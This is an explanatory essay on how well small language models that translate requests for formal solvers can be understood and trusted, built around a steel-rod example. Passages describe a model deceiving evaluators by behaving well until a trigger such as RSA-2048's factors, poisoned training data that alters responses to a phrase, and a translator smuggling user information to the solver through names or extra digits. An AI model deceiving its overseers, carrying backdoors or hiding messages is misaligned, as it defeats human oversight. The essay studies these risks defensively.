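# What it would mean for an interface language model to be well understood

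## The translator between people and a formal solver

An interface language model is a language model that passes messages between people and another computer system. In some proposals for safer artificial intelligence (AI), the other system is a very capable solver that works only on formal statements. A formal statement is a problem written in a language with exact rules, such as a set of equations with constraints or a theorem to be proved in a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step). The designers give the solver no information about people. The interface model, or translator, turns a person's request into a formal statement (the inbound leg) and the solver's answer into words for the user (the outbound leg).

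Modest versions of the arrangement already exist. *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges*, from MIT News, describes one for problems such as how a company can minimise its costs while meeting a 23 percent increase in demand. The user describes the problem in ordinary words, and a large language model (LLM) encodes the description for an optimisation solver, a program that searches for the best values of some quantities within stated limits. This system uses a solver because language models often do badly when they attempt such planning problems directly. The safety proposals divide the labour in the same way, but their aim is to get useful work out of a system too powerful for anyone to trust with broad knowledge of the human world.

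### A steel rod

Suppose a user asks for the thinnest steel rod that will hang a load of 2,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 kilograms, with a safety factor of two. The request leaves the grade of steel open. Assume that the user settles on a grade with a yield strength of 250 megapascals, which means that the steel starts to stretch permanently when it carries more than 250 newtons on each square millimetre of its cross-section. A safety factor of two means that the rod must be able to bear twice the load before that happens. If *A* is the cross-section in square millimetres, and the rod's own weight is small enough to ignore, the formal statement is:

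minimise *A*, subject to (2 × 2,000) / *A* ≤ 250 and *A* > 0.

The solver returns 4,000 / 250 = 16 square millimetres, and the translator tells the user that a round rod about 4.5 millimetres across is thick enough.

Suppose the translator drops the safety factor on the inbound leg. The constraint becomes 2,000 / *A* ≤ 250, and the solver returns 8 square millimetres, a rod about 3.2 millimetres across. The full load brings this rod exactly to its yield point, so a jolt could stretch it permanently. Checking the solver's work would not reveal the error, because the solver correctly solved the problem it was given. The error is in the translation, which was not faithful. A faithful translation produces a formal statement of what the person asked for, with nothing material added, dropped or changed.

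Correct grammar in the formal language doesn't guarantee a correct translation either. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) built translators that turn instructions to a robot into temporal logic, a notation for what must happen eventually, always or never. "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" becomes a formula with two parts, *eventually street 5* and *never parking lot 2*. The translators are built to output only valid formulas, but the researchers point out that a valid formula may still not mean what the user intended.

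Errors of this kind are common in practice. In *Large Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 (August 2025 version), on scheduling meetings, planning trips and solving logic puzzles. Each model wrote a program that stated the constraints, and running the program produced the plan. When the program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times, which fixed most of those failures. The more persistent failure was a program that ran without crashing but returned a plan that broke one of the user's constraints. They examined 80 examples by hand to find the causes of such errors. Most came from constraints that the model had misstated, for example by confusing a start time with an end time. Misstated constraints accounted for 95 percent of the errors of Qwen3, a 32-billion-parameter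 model. Missing constraints were much rarer. This suggests that a translator is more likely to write the wrong safety factor than to omit it, though the sample is small and these tasks are very different from engineering.

### Drexler's design

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a detailed plan for such a system years before today's language models. It assumes a deliberately difficult situation in which AI systems can already improve themselves rapidly, their contents are opaque, economic pressure ensures that people will use them anyway, and no adequate method of controlling them is ready. Drexler looked for a way to get useful answers in the meantime.

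In Drexler's plan, operators first have an existing AI system build the smallest system that can still learn new subjects in general. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest description of a thing.) This learner would shed knowledge such as vocabulary, history and geography, which takes up space and is easy to teach again later. It could not work this knowledge out for itself, since logic alone does not determine the words of English or Chinese. The operators then teach separate copies of the learner one specialty each, using material they have measured and audited. Drexler called this control over inputs "knowledge metering". They may shrink each specialist again, keeping only what its specialty needs and perhaps removing its ability to learn. Finally, they link the specialists together, with one handling communication with human users.

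In an appendix he worked the plan out for engineering design, and the rod request can serve as an example. The user talks to a "chat-and-sketch-bot", whose knowledge covers the engineering field and the user's language and preferences. It passes annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria to a specification generator, which produces a formal and essentially physical description of the task. For the rod, that description would be the inequality above. An explanation generator turns physical descriptions back into a form that the chatbot can present. It also relays problems to the user when the specification generator flags a requirement, such as the unstated grade of steel, as ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to satisfy.

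Design generators propose candidates, and design evaluators score them against physical constraints and performance criteria, using simulations where necessary. A curator catalogues designs that are both new and good so that later searches can draw on them. Drexler wrote that the human-facing components play no part in this engineering.

A single language model now does the work that Drexler assigned to the chat-and-sketch-bot, the specification generator and the explanation generator. In his version, a person could inspect the diagrams and tables that pass between the conversation and the formal description, but a language model that goes straight from the user's sentence to the inequality produces no such intermediate step unless its designers ask for one.

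Drexler also proposed that any of the specialists could start every task from a fixed initial state. The translator would then carry nothing over from one user's request to the next, so the system could not build up knowledge about its users. He noted that this is good engineering practice anyway, since it keeps behaviour consistent and makes faults easier to trace. It also matters to anyone judging the translator, because findings about a system that changes with use go out of date. He allowed only a narrow record of results, such as the catalogue of designs, to accumulate.

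He did not claim that these measures guarantee safety. Safe components can combine into a risky whole. Reasoning about how to achieve a goal ranges continuously from circuit design to strategic planning, so a system that follows his template exactly could still be dangerous. He also thought it might be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of informal world knowledge.

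### Why the knowledge of people moves to the translator

In Drexler's plan, the inner specialists lack knowledge of people because nobody teaches it to them. Kumar and Garrabrant argued in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* that researchers should make that ignorance a goal in itself. They use "human model" to mean a system's learned model of what people want, approve of or do.

Their main reason concerns audits. Suppose a powerful system designs a transit network for a new city, and people review the design before anyone builds it. If the system contains a model of human approval, it may have found a design that pleases the reviewers but moves passengers badly, so the reviewers' approval is weak evidence. Without such a model, the system could not have aimed at looking good, so a design that looks good is more likely to be good. They compare the two systems to two students, one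 who studied past exam papers and one who studied the subject. A high mark from the first student reveals less about how well that student knows the subject. Removing the human model does not remove the problem entirely, because developers who keep rejecting odd-looking designs and rebuilding the system also select, more weakly, for designs that fool them.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about mistakes in construction. A coding error that reverses a system's goal does less damage when the goal is solving puzzles than when it concerns human welfare. A good psychological model of people would help a faulty system find the mistakes its overseers are likely to make. And a system that accurately encodes human values and acts on them gives outsiders something to threaten. They also raised two concerns that were more speculative. A detailed simulation of a person might itself have experiences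 that matter morally, and a system that predicts goal-directed people might come to contain goal-directed parts, though they thought this last risk would increase only slightly.

A serious argument against keeping the solver ignorant of people is that it rules out supervising how the solver reasons, which might have made it safer. People who give feedback on a system's reasoning, and not only on its output, also pass it information about themselves. Losing this supervision matters less for a solver whose answers other programs can check, such as a proof or the area of a rod, than for one that gives advice.

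The larger difficulty is that someone must still convert what people want into problems that don't mention people. The online essay *Alignment as Translation* treats this translation as the central problem of making AI do what people want, because a precise model of the world does not come divided into the things people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant's position requires either humans or systems without human models to do the converting, and they admitted that they could not see how to automate it without modelling humans.

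A language model used as the translator breaks that requirement, because it learned its language from human writing and could not do the job otherwise. To write the inequality for the rod, it must treat "thinnest" as a request for the smallest cross-section, "hang" as a pull along the rod's length, and "safety factor" as a multiplier on the load. The translator therefore contains the knowledge of people that the designers kept out of the solver, and brings some of the same danger. The audit problem returns when the model explains the solver's answer to the user, because the model also contains information about which explanations people find convincing. The separation is also slightly incomplete. Kumar and Garrabrant observed that even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever set them, and a long series of rods, brackets and beams, each with a safety factor of two, would carry some information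 about the builders' habits.

The need for trust also shifts from the solver to the translator. A program can check the solver's answer against the formal statement exactly, but it can't check with the same certainty that the formal statement matches the user's request, because the request is in ordinary language. A user who cannot read inequalities depends on the translator both to formalize the request and to explain the answer.

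### What a language model consists of

A language model takes in and produces text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the stored numbers that determine how it responds. A model with two billion parameters consists of those numbers and a comparatively short program that combines them with the input. In a common format that uses two bytes per number, the parameters take up about four gigabytes.

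Most of the parameters are weights, and people often use the two words interchangeably. A weight sets how strongly one quantity inside the model influences another at the next step of the calculation. Programmers don't choose its value, and a single weight rarely means anything by itself.

Training sets the model's weights, which start at random values. Developers run the model over a great deal of text. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it more briefly on examples of a particular job. For a translator, the examples might be English requests paired with their formal statements.

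Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change from one request to the next. When the model processes the rod request, its activations have to carry the information that the user asked for a safety factor of two, or that number could appear in the formal statement only by luck.

Drexler had already noted that learning systems of his day had compact specifications, but that training filled them with megabytes of opaque numerical content. A small translator now contains gigabytes of it.

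### Why a small model

In judging translators, a "small" model means one with roughly a hundred million to a few billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models that Amonkar and colleagues tested, has 671 billion. The argument that small models are safer is that they have fewer parts to examine and less capacity for elaborate plans of their own, while the solver supplies the ability they lack. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2023) made part of this case in *Frugal LMs Trained to Invoke Symbolic Solvers Achieve Parameter-Efficient Arithmetic Reasoning*, where they trained language models to turn arithmetic word problems into formal expressions for a symbolic solver. They argued that a single massive model with every skill is hard to diagnose and interpret, whereas their own set-up stayed easy to diagnose. They measured a gain in accuracy, about 31 percentage points on one set of problems for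 a model with 6 billion parameters, but ease of diagnosis was a motive for the design and needs separate evidence.

Other developers choose small models for reasons unrelated to understanding them. Schön and colleagues needed a translator that runs on the robot itself, with little power and often no network. Zhao, Di and colleagues (2026) built *MiniOpt* so that companies could keep private data on their own machines and avoid high training costs. MiniOpt is the existing system most similar to the rod translator. It sorts a problem in plain language into variables, an objective, constraints, sets and parameters, and then writes a program that calls a solver. (Here "parameters" means the problem's given constants, such as 2,000, 2 and 250 in the rod problem, not the parameters of the language model.) Zhao and colleagues also found that when the constants were in separate files, language models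 often wrote code that loaded the files correctly but then put invented numbers into the constraints. MiniOpt's performance dropped less than other models' did when the constants were moved to separate files.

For mathematics, the usual target is Lean 4, the language of a widely used proof assistant. In *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, Shebzukhov (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters to write Lean statements and a second model to translate them back into English, then scored how closely the returned English matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. The model scored 0.093 without fine-tuning and 0.669 after the full training. This score can overstate the quality of the translation into Lean, because when the supposed Lean code looked like ordinary English, the second model sometimes repeated the original sentence and received a perfect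 score. In *MathForm*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model for Lean 4.

| Model | Parameters | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| LAYA, as adapted for robots | 421 million | Temporal logic |
| Qwen3.5-2B, as fine-tuned by Shebzukhov | 2 billion | Lean 4 statements |
| MiniOpt-3B and MiniOpt-8B | 3 and 8 billion | Optimisation problems and solver programs |
| MathForm-8B | 8 billion | Lean 4 statements |
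| ReForm-32B | 32 billion | Lean 4 statements |

Larger models do not always translate better. Pu and colleagues report that at least one of MathForm-8B's eight attempts passed a check for consistency with the original wording on 72 percent of problems, averaged over six problem sets, compared with 68 percent for ReForm-32B. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for TLA+, a language for describing how computer systems should behave. A model with 8 billion parameters had the best result on one of the study's checks, passing 14 of 26 specifications, and larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones.

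These scores are still low for a component that people would have to rely on, and eight attempts at each problem is a generous allowance. MathForm-8B produced a statement that the Lean compiler accepted for 88 percent of the problems, so for about one problem in six it wrote acceptable Lean but never passed the check on meaning. Pu and colleagues note that a plausible statement can compile and still "drop a key assumption", which is the fault in the 8-millimetre rod's inequality. MathForm-8B is also too large to count as small here. The smallest model in the table needs only 421 million parameters, partly because it picks the parts of a formula from a fixed list of options, which is a much narrower job than writing free text.

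## What has to be true of the translator, and what "understood" can mean

Accuracy scores count every wrong translation equally, but anyone relying on a translator also needs to know what kinds of mistakes it makes. A translation error that makes a rod too thick wastes a little steel, while one that makes it too thin may cause the rod to drop its load.

An average-case claim gives the translator's failure rate on typical inputs, such as at most one mistranslation per thousand requests from a particular workshop. A stronger, worst-case claim is that the translator never fails on any input in a stated class, for example that it never omits the safety factor from a request that mentions one. A large sample of ordinary requests can support the average-case claim but can't establish the worst-case claim, because there are endless ways to mention a safety factor in English.

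### Six failures on one rod

The simplest failure is a mistranslation. If the translator divides the load by the safety factor instead of multiplying, it writes (2,000 / 2) / *A* ≤ 250, and the solver returns 4 square millimetres, a rod about 2.3 millimetres across. The full load would stress that rod to twice its yield strength. An average-case claim is often enough for errors like this, provided the test requests resemble the real ones. The errors happen on ordinary requests, so an ordinary sample contains them at roughly the rate seen in real use. The user can then decide whether that rate is tolerable or whether an engineer should check each result.

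The request also didn't specify the grade of steel. Suppose the translator doesn't ask and assumes a yield strength of 355 megapascals. The solver then returns about 11.3 square millimetres. If the user's steel is actually the 250-megapascal grade, the true safety factor is about 1.4. People often leave things out of requests, so an average-case claim is enough for most gaps, especially if the translator has to list its assumptions where the user can correct them. But a guess that somebody's safety depends on needs the same strict treatment as a dropped condition.

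Nothing alerts the user when the model drops a condition, such as the safety factor whose omission led to the 8-square-millimetre rod. For conditions that protect people, users need a worst-case claim. A short program outside the model could provide part of one by rejecting any formal statement that lacks a number from the request. It would catch the missing safety factor of two. But it would accept the statement that divides by two, and it could not check conditions without numbers, such as "must not rust".

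When the translator passes a correct answer from the solver to the user, it may explain it in a slanted way. Suppose the user has mentioned owning some 4-millimetre rod. The solver's answer calls for about 4.5 millimetres, but the translator reports that the 4-millimetre rod "will carry the load comfortably". That is arguably true, since the rod would begin to stretch only at about 1.6 times the load, but the user asked for a safety factor of two and now believes the rod provides it. User ratings are a poor measure of this failure because misled users don't know to report it. A high average rating is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are sound, and a user who will base a decision on an explanation needs a claim about the worst case. Printing the solver's own figure beside the explanation would help.

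Averages also hide different behaviour on rare inputs, which only a worst-case claim covers. An old drawing might give the load as 200 kiloponds, a disused unit equal to about 9.8 newtons. A translator that reads this as 200 newtons would get a cross-section of 1.6 square millimetres, and the rod would snap. If one request in 100,000 uses kiloponds, the translator could fail on every one of them and still be right 99.999 percent of the time. Someone might even cause such behaviour deliberately, by slipping examples into the training data that change the model's response to a certain phrase.

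The remaining failure damages the separation between the solver and people, though it does no harm to the rod. Formal languages usually let the writer name quantities and add comments, so a translator might name the load *weight_of_daughter_on_swing* and pass a fact about the user's family to the solver. One leak reveals little, but leaks add up over thousands of requests and can't be undone, so the designers need a worst-case claim. They can make one for names and comments, because a program can delete every comment and rename every quantity *x1*, *x2* and so on before the statement reaches the solver. Numbers are harder, because a translator that writes 2,000.0137 newtons instead of 2,000 could put a message in the extra digits. Rounding would prevent that, but the choice of problems would still leak a little information.

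Small programs like these give firm guarantees about narrow properties, and nobody has to understand the translator to use them. But they can't check whether a statement means what the user meant, so people have to depend on what they know about the translator for that.

### Four senses of "understood"

"Well understood" can mean that somebody can predict the translator's outputs. An engineer who has worked with the translator for a year might read the rod request and correctly predict the inequality the translator will produce, even with no idea how it works.

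"Understood" can also mean that somebody can explain the workings. For a language model, this means explaining how its weights and activations turn the word "two" into a multiplier on the load. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), a philosophical paper about computer simulations, describes two ways in which a person can fail to know the steps of a computation. The person may have no access to the steps, or may have access but be unable to survey them, which means checking them all in the time available. Anyone who holds the translator's weights has full access but cannot survey the steps. A model with 2 billion parameters carries out roughly 4 billion multiplications and additions for each token, and checking them at one per second would take more than 120 years. Any explanation that a person can use is therefore a summary, and a summary can omit the part that causes a failure.

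In a third sense, the translator is understood when somebody can trace its behaviour to its training. Perhaps it treats "safety factor" as a multiplier because thousands of its fine-tuning examples did. Lillicrap and Kording argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that the code that trains a network is far easier to understand than the trained network, because fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. But the same training code could produce a good or a bad translator, depending on the examples, so this kind of understanding has to include the data.

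Finally, people may know the limits of the translator's competence. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) discusses a rescue robot that draws radiation maps for the police. Its makers designed the map for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who enters a contaminated laboratory has to know that the map may miss other sources. The officer can use it well without knowing how the software works. Similarly, people might know that the translator handles rods and beams under steady loads in metric units, and that they shouldn't trust it with anything else.

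Researchers can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of Ptolemy's model of the heavens, which predicted the positions of the planets very accurately but was wrong about how they move. Conversely, researchers might find the mechanism that multiplies the load by the safety factor and still not know which wordings trigger it.

Each kind also helps with different failures. Prediction and known limits are most useful for mistakes on ordinary requests, where people have experience to draw on. The other two can help with rare inputs, where people have little experience. Someone who searched the training data and found no mention of kiloponds would have reason to expect errors with that unit before any user met one. Someone who found that the model converts units by a general method, rather than by recalling each conversion, could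 say something about how it would handle units that nobody has tested.

Even if researchers establish that last kind of finding on common requests, it might not apply to rare ones. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) survey the evidence on how far language models themselves understand things. They conclude that sophisticated mechanisms exist inside a model alongside crude ones that rely on shallow patterns. A translator could therefore have a general method for units and use it for newtons and pounds, yet fall back on a word association for kiloponds.

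A model can be simple and still be hard to understand. Lipton (2016) questioned the common assumption that people can interpret linear models, which add up weighted inputs, but not deep neural networks. A weighted sum of ten thousand quantities has a simple form, but no one can hold it in mind. Likewise, a developer who calls a small translator well understood still has to say in which sense.

### Hubinger's case for testing the developers

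In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2023) proposed making the understanding of a model something that evaluators could require. At the time, laboratories tested new models mostly by examining their behaviour. Hubinger thought these tests worked well for finding out what a model can do, but he doubted that they could show whether it would keep acting as its developers intended, because a capable model might deceive its evaluators. It might behave well during testing in order to pursue other aims later, or it might imitate what it predicts a deceptive system would do.

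Catching a deceptive model means outwitting a capable adversary. Preventing deception during training may not require that, so checking for deception could be harder than preventing it. Hubinger therefore worried that regulators might settle on behavioural tests too early. If passing them counted as being safe, laboratories would have little reason to do the more difficult work.

He proposed instead to evaluate the developers, who would have to show that they understood "what sort of model they got and why they got it". The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable, and behavioural tests would continue alongside it. He expected the public to find this reasonable, since other industries do not normally deploy powerful systems without understanding them.

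Hubinger admitted it was very unclear how developers could prove they understood a model. He wanted a standard that accepted any route to understanding, including knowledge of the training process, so that it would outlast any one research technique. He also wanted it to require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and he wasn't sure anyone had yet understood any model that well.

Hubinger then considered three existing techniques and found none of them sufficient. In causal scrubbing, researchers state which parts of a model they think produce a behaviour, replace activity that their hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activity from other inputs, and check whether the behaviour survives. He objected that a useless explanation can pass. If researchers declare that the whole model matters, they have nothing to replace, so the behaviour survives. (A commenter replied that Redwood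 Research, an AI safety organisation, was experimenting with penalties for larger explanations.) In auditing games, investigators use their tools to work out how a set of models differ. Hubinger thought this measured the quality of the tools, not how well anyone understood a particular model.

In the third technique, developers predict how their model will behave in new situations. This is attractive because people most want to know whether the model will do something terrible, which is itself a prediction. But success in situations that evaluators can set up may not carry over to the dangerous ones, some of which nobody can set up. Hubinger's example involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A model could behave well until it saw the prime factors, and testers who don't have the factors can't create that situation.

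A developer could also predict a model's behavior without understanding it, by training a similar model and watching what that one does. For the rod translator, this would take little compute and would probably be quite accurate. The developer trains a second translator on the same data, gives it a thousand requests, and reports its outputs as predictions about the first, without learning why either model writes what it writes. This would still be of some use, since it would show how often translators trained this way make ordinary mistakes. But both would probably misread kiloponds in the same way, and the developer would find out only by happening to try kiloponds. Evaluators could rule out this method by forbidding any helper model whose outputs the developers can't predict unaided, but then perhaps no one could pass the test, even for a language model with a few million parameters.

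In comments under the essay, Hubinger suggested another test, in which developers would have to correct any failure someone finds only by removing training data. Success would be evidence that they knew what the model had learned from which examples. A reader objected that retraining a model near the frontier would cost too much, and Hubinger agreed. The objection is much weaker for a small translator, because developers can afford to fine-tune one many times. Hubinger also wrote that any measure of understanding should aim at worst-case guarantees, because an average over a narrow set of inputs would have the same weakness that evaluators were trying to avoid in behavioural tests.

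Four months after the essay, he set out the assumption behind each kind of evaluation in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). Testing a model without fine-tuning it assumes that the model isn't gaming the test. Fine-tuning the model on the task first makes it harder for the model to hide an ability, and he expected fine-tuning on ready-made examples to stay reliable for a long time. But these tests show what a model can do after training for the task, and the user of a translator wants to know what it does by default. For evaluations based on understanding, he wrote three question marks in place of the key assumption.

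How much of this applies to a small translator is debatable. A model has to be fairly capable to tell a test from real use and act on the difference. Hubinger also wanted the demands to grow with a model's capability, so a translator of 2 billion parameters would face mild ones. That seems wrong here, because the translator passes on the answers of a far more capable solver, and the harm it can do depends on the solver's power as well as its own. A standard for translators would have to take the whole system into account.

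### Whether reliability is enough

Many philosophers deny that trust requires any such understanding. Durán and Formanek build on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup that an unreliable machine made by luck does not. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

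Durán and Formanek apply this to computations that nobody can survey and call the result computational reliabilism: if a person's belief about a result comes from a reliable computation, the person has justification for it. They add a requirement that Goldman's theory lacks. It isn't enough for the computation to be reliable in fact, because researchers who rely on it must also be able to give reasons for thinking so. They name four sources of such reasons, which carry over to the translator fairly naturally:

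| Source of reliability | What it could mean for the translator |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the software runs the model correctly, and comparing its statements with what users meant |
| Robustness analysis | Seeing whether translators built in different ways write equivalent inequalities |
| A history of successes and failures | A record of past requests and of the rods that held or failed |
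| Expert knowledge | Engineers' judgement of its statements |

They consider expert knowledge on its own a rather weak source, and verification and validation stronger ones because they rest on mathematics. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability provides "defeasible reasons" to act on a system's outputs, meaning reasons that later evidence can overturn.

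The most persuasive examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, while plausible explanations have done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and only clinical trials showed that they were wrong. If they had put careful testing ahead of explanation, fewer women would have had the operation. Structural engineers know the relevant causes well enough to explain why a rod of 16 square millimetres will hold. But the doubtful component in the rod example is the translator, and our knowledge of how it handles English is closer to medicine than to the theory of steel. The people who would otherwise do the translating are opaque too. Nobody can inspect the neurons of an engineer who turns a customer's wishes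 into an inequality, so customers go by qualifications and past work.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) uses the same reasoning to conclude that doctors can have grounds to trust an opaque system's results. Some supporters of this position have called it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer interpretable systems over more accurate ones, because patients die of avoidable errors.

A related argument is that interpretability is the wrong goal. The word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and those who demand it usually want something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that a system doesn't discriminate. If they stated that aim directly, they might find a better way to reach it. In the rod example, a user who worries that the safety factor is missing gets more protection from a program that compares numbers than from a diagram of the model's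 activations.

Durán adds a case in which looking inside a system would not have helped. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to label people as criminal or non-criminal from their faces, and reported about 95 percent accuracy. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. A full account of how the network measured eyes and mouths would explain how it reached each label, but would not give anyone a reason to believe that a face shows whether someone is a criminal.

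The case is also a reason not to equate reliability with a high score. Durán argues that developers can manufacture accuracy through their choice of data and settings, and he asks for further evidence, including sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other experts.

Most critics of reliabilism accept that reliability can justify trust, but ask how anyone would know that a system is reliable. A neural network trained on hospital records once rated patients with asthma as less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The records were accurate, but these patients survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the network's score to decide who needed less care would have endangered them, and its good results on past records did not reveal this. Researchers found the problem because they could see how a more transparent model weighted asthma, and they chose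 to use that model even though it was less accurate.

A record of success supports trust only for cases like those in the record. This is probably the central point of the dispute, and for the translator it means that reliabilism is strongest on plain mistranslations and much weaker on kiloponds. The comparison with aspirin has another limit. A drug doesn't act differently because it is being tested, but Hubinger worries that a sufficiently capable model might.

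Schmidt and Blatt object instead that computational reliabilism never states how reliable is reliable enough. They argue that the threshold should rise with the stakes, and borrow an example from the theory of knowledge. A driver who plans to make a deposit sees a long queue at the bank on a Friday and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would cost only a small fine, driving home is sensible. If it would be disastrous, the driver ought to check the opening hours first, although the memory is equally good in both cases. By the same reasoning, a translator might be reliable enough for a rod that holds a sign in an empty storeroom but not for one that holds the same sign over a pavement.

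They also argue that reliability is a property of the person and the system together. When the rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's weaknesses stays cautious. The same output leads the developer to a well-founded belief and the novice to a badly founded one. An engineer might be uneasy about a 3.2-millimetre rod for a 200-kilogram load. The translator is largely for people who wouldn't be, so tests in which engineers review its output will overstate how safe it is for everyone else.

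Some of the medical literature reaches similar conclusions. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, holds that opacity is a problem to the extent that it undermines two purposes: ensuring that a system works beyond the cases it was built on, and helping doctors and machines decide well together. For an interface model, the first purpose applies to rare requests and the second to the explanation on the outbound leg. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge of lethal prejudice by pointing out that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and the more accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors won't use it.

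*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation, produced after the fact, can give users a better working sense of a system and make the decisions they reach with it more accurate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that developers should instead build models that people can interpret from the start. An approximate explanation seems useful for teaching people the limits of a translator, but it is a weak basis for a worst-case claim because the inputs on which it misdescribes the model may be the ones that cause harm.

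Most users can't judge any of this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. They concede that full transparency is often unattainable or too expensive, but they insist that certifiers receive what they call a construction model, a document that lists the system's main elements and how they interact, the problems the developers foresee in use, and the measures they have taken against them. A certifier who knows nothing about the inside of the system doesn't know where to look for errors. For the translator, the main elements would include its training text, since a certifier who can't find out whether that text mentioned kiloponds has little reason to test for them.

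## Finding out what the model was trained on

Whether a certifier can find out if the training text mentioned kiloponds depends on what the model's developer has published. Some developers release only the finished weights. Others also release a summary of their sources or a searchable copy of the complete training text. A few also publish the order in which the model was trained on the text, the training code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

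### Weights alone

Developers of "open-weight" models let anyone download the weights but keep the training text private. According to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, these developers often disclose little about that text beyond the number of tokens. Qwen3.5-2B, which Shebzukhov fine-tuned to write Lean statements, is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

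Anyone judging a translator built on such a model can still read the fine-tuning examples if the builder shares them, but not the text used to train the original model. The judge could ask the model what a kilopond is, and a correct answer would suggest that the text covered the unit. A wrong answer would be a warning, but it wouldn't show which other old units the model might get wrong. The judge also can't tell whether a larger model wrote some of the text.

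### A summary of sources

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and describe the material they collected from the web. They must also list the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content supplied. Small and medium-sized companies only need to list the top 5 percent or the top 1,000 domains.

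Providers don't have to identify individual works or give the proportions of their sources. They report the total amount of data only within one of three very broad ranges. If they used training data generated by another AI model, they name that model if it is on the market and otherwise describe it. If a company modifies an existing model so heavily that the company legally becomes the provider of a new one, it names the original and reports only the data it added. Someone judging that company's translator would also need the original model's summary.

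For the rod translator, a complete summary would show whether the developer drew heavily on engineering websites and which commercial model, if any, wrote training examples. It would not show how often the text discussed yield strength or whether it mentioned kiloponds.

Few summaries are complete. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) five days after enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The group graded 38 summaries using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version, so nobody can look up the pages.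 No provider listed the specific websites it had crawled. The group found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, so someone judging a Qwen-based translator would have had no summary to read. The group's undated overview page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives larger counts of 80 summaries found and 46 missing.

A summary can get a poor grade even when the training data are public. Apertus's developers publish its training data, but the group's assessment of Apertus v1.5 (2026) gave the model's summary 54 percent for transparency, largely because the summary mentioned web crawlers without describing them.

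### Text that anyone can search

A judge who has the full training text can count the passages that mention a given topic. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) released eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text, along with two 7-billion-parameter language models, called Comma, and the exact mixture used to train them. A judge of a translator built on Comma could search that mixture for "kilopond", read each passage that mentions it, and check whether any gives the conversion to newtons.

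Such counts help predict mistakes. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) compared how well language models did arithmetic with how often the numbers appeared in their training text. In some tests, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models, cites this as evidence that the training text shapes later behaviour. The finding suggests that a judge should test a model most thoroughly on material that is rare in its training text.

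The judge can also check whether test questions appeared in the training text. If the training text included the rod problem and its answer, a correct inequality would show little about how the model handles new requests. But a search for the exact wording misses reworded copies.

### Data, order, code and checkpoints

Pythia, a family of models that the non-profit research group EleutherAI released in 2023, set the pattern for full disclosure. EleutherAI trained all the models on the same text in the same order and published 154 checkpoints for each. Researchers still use them, but they are weak by current standards. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out the Pythia models with fewer than 410 million parameters because they performed poorly.

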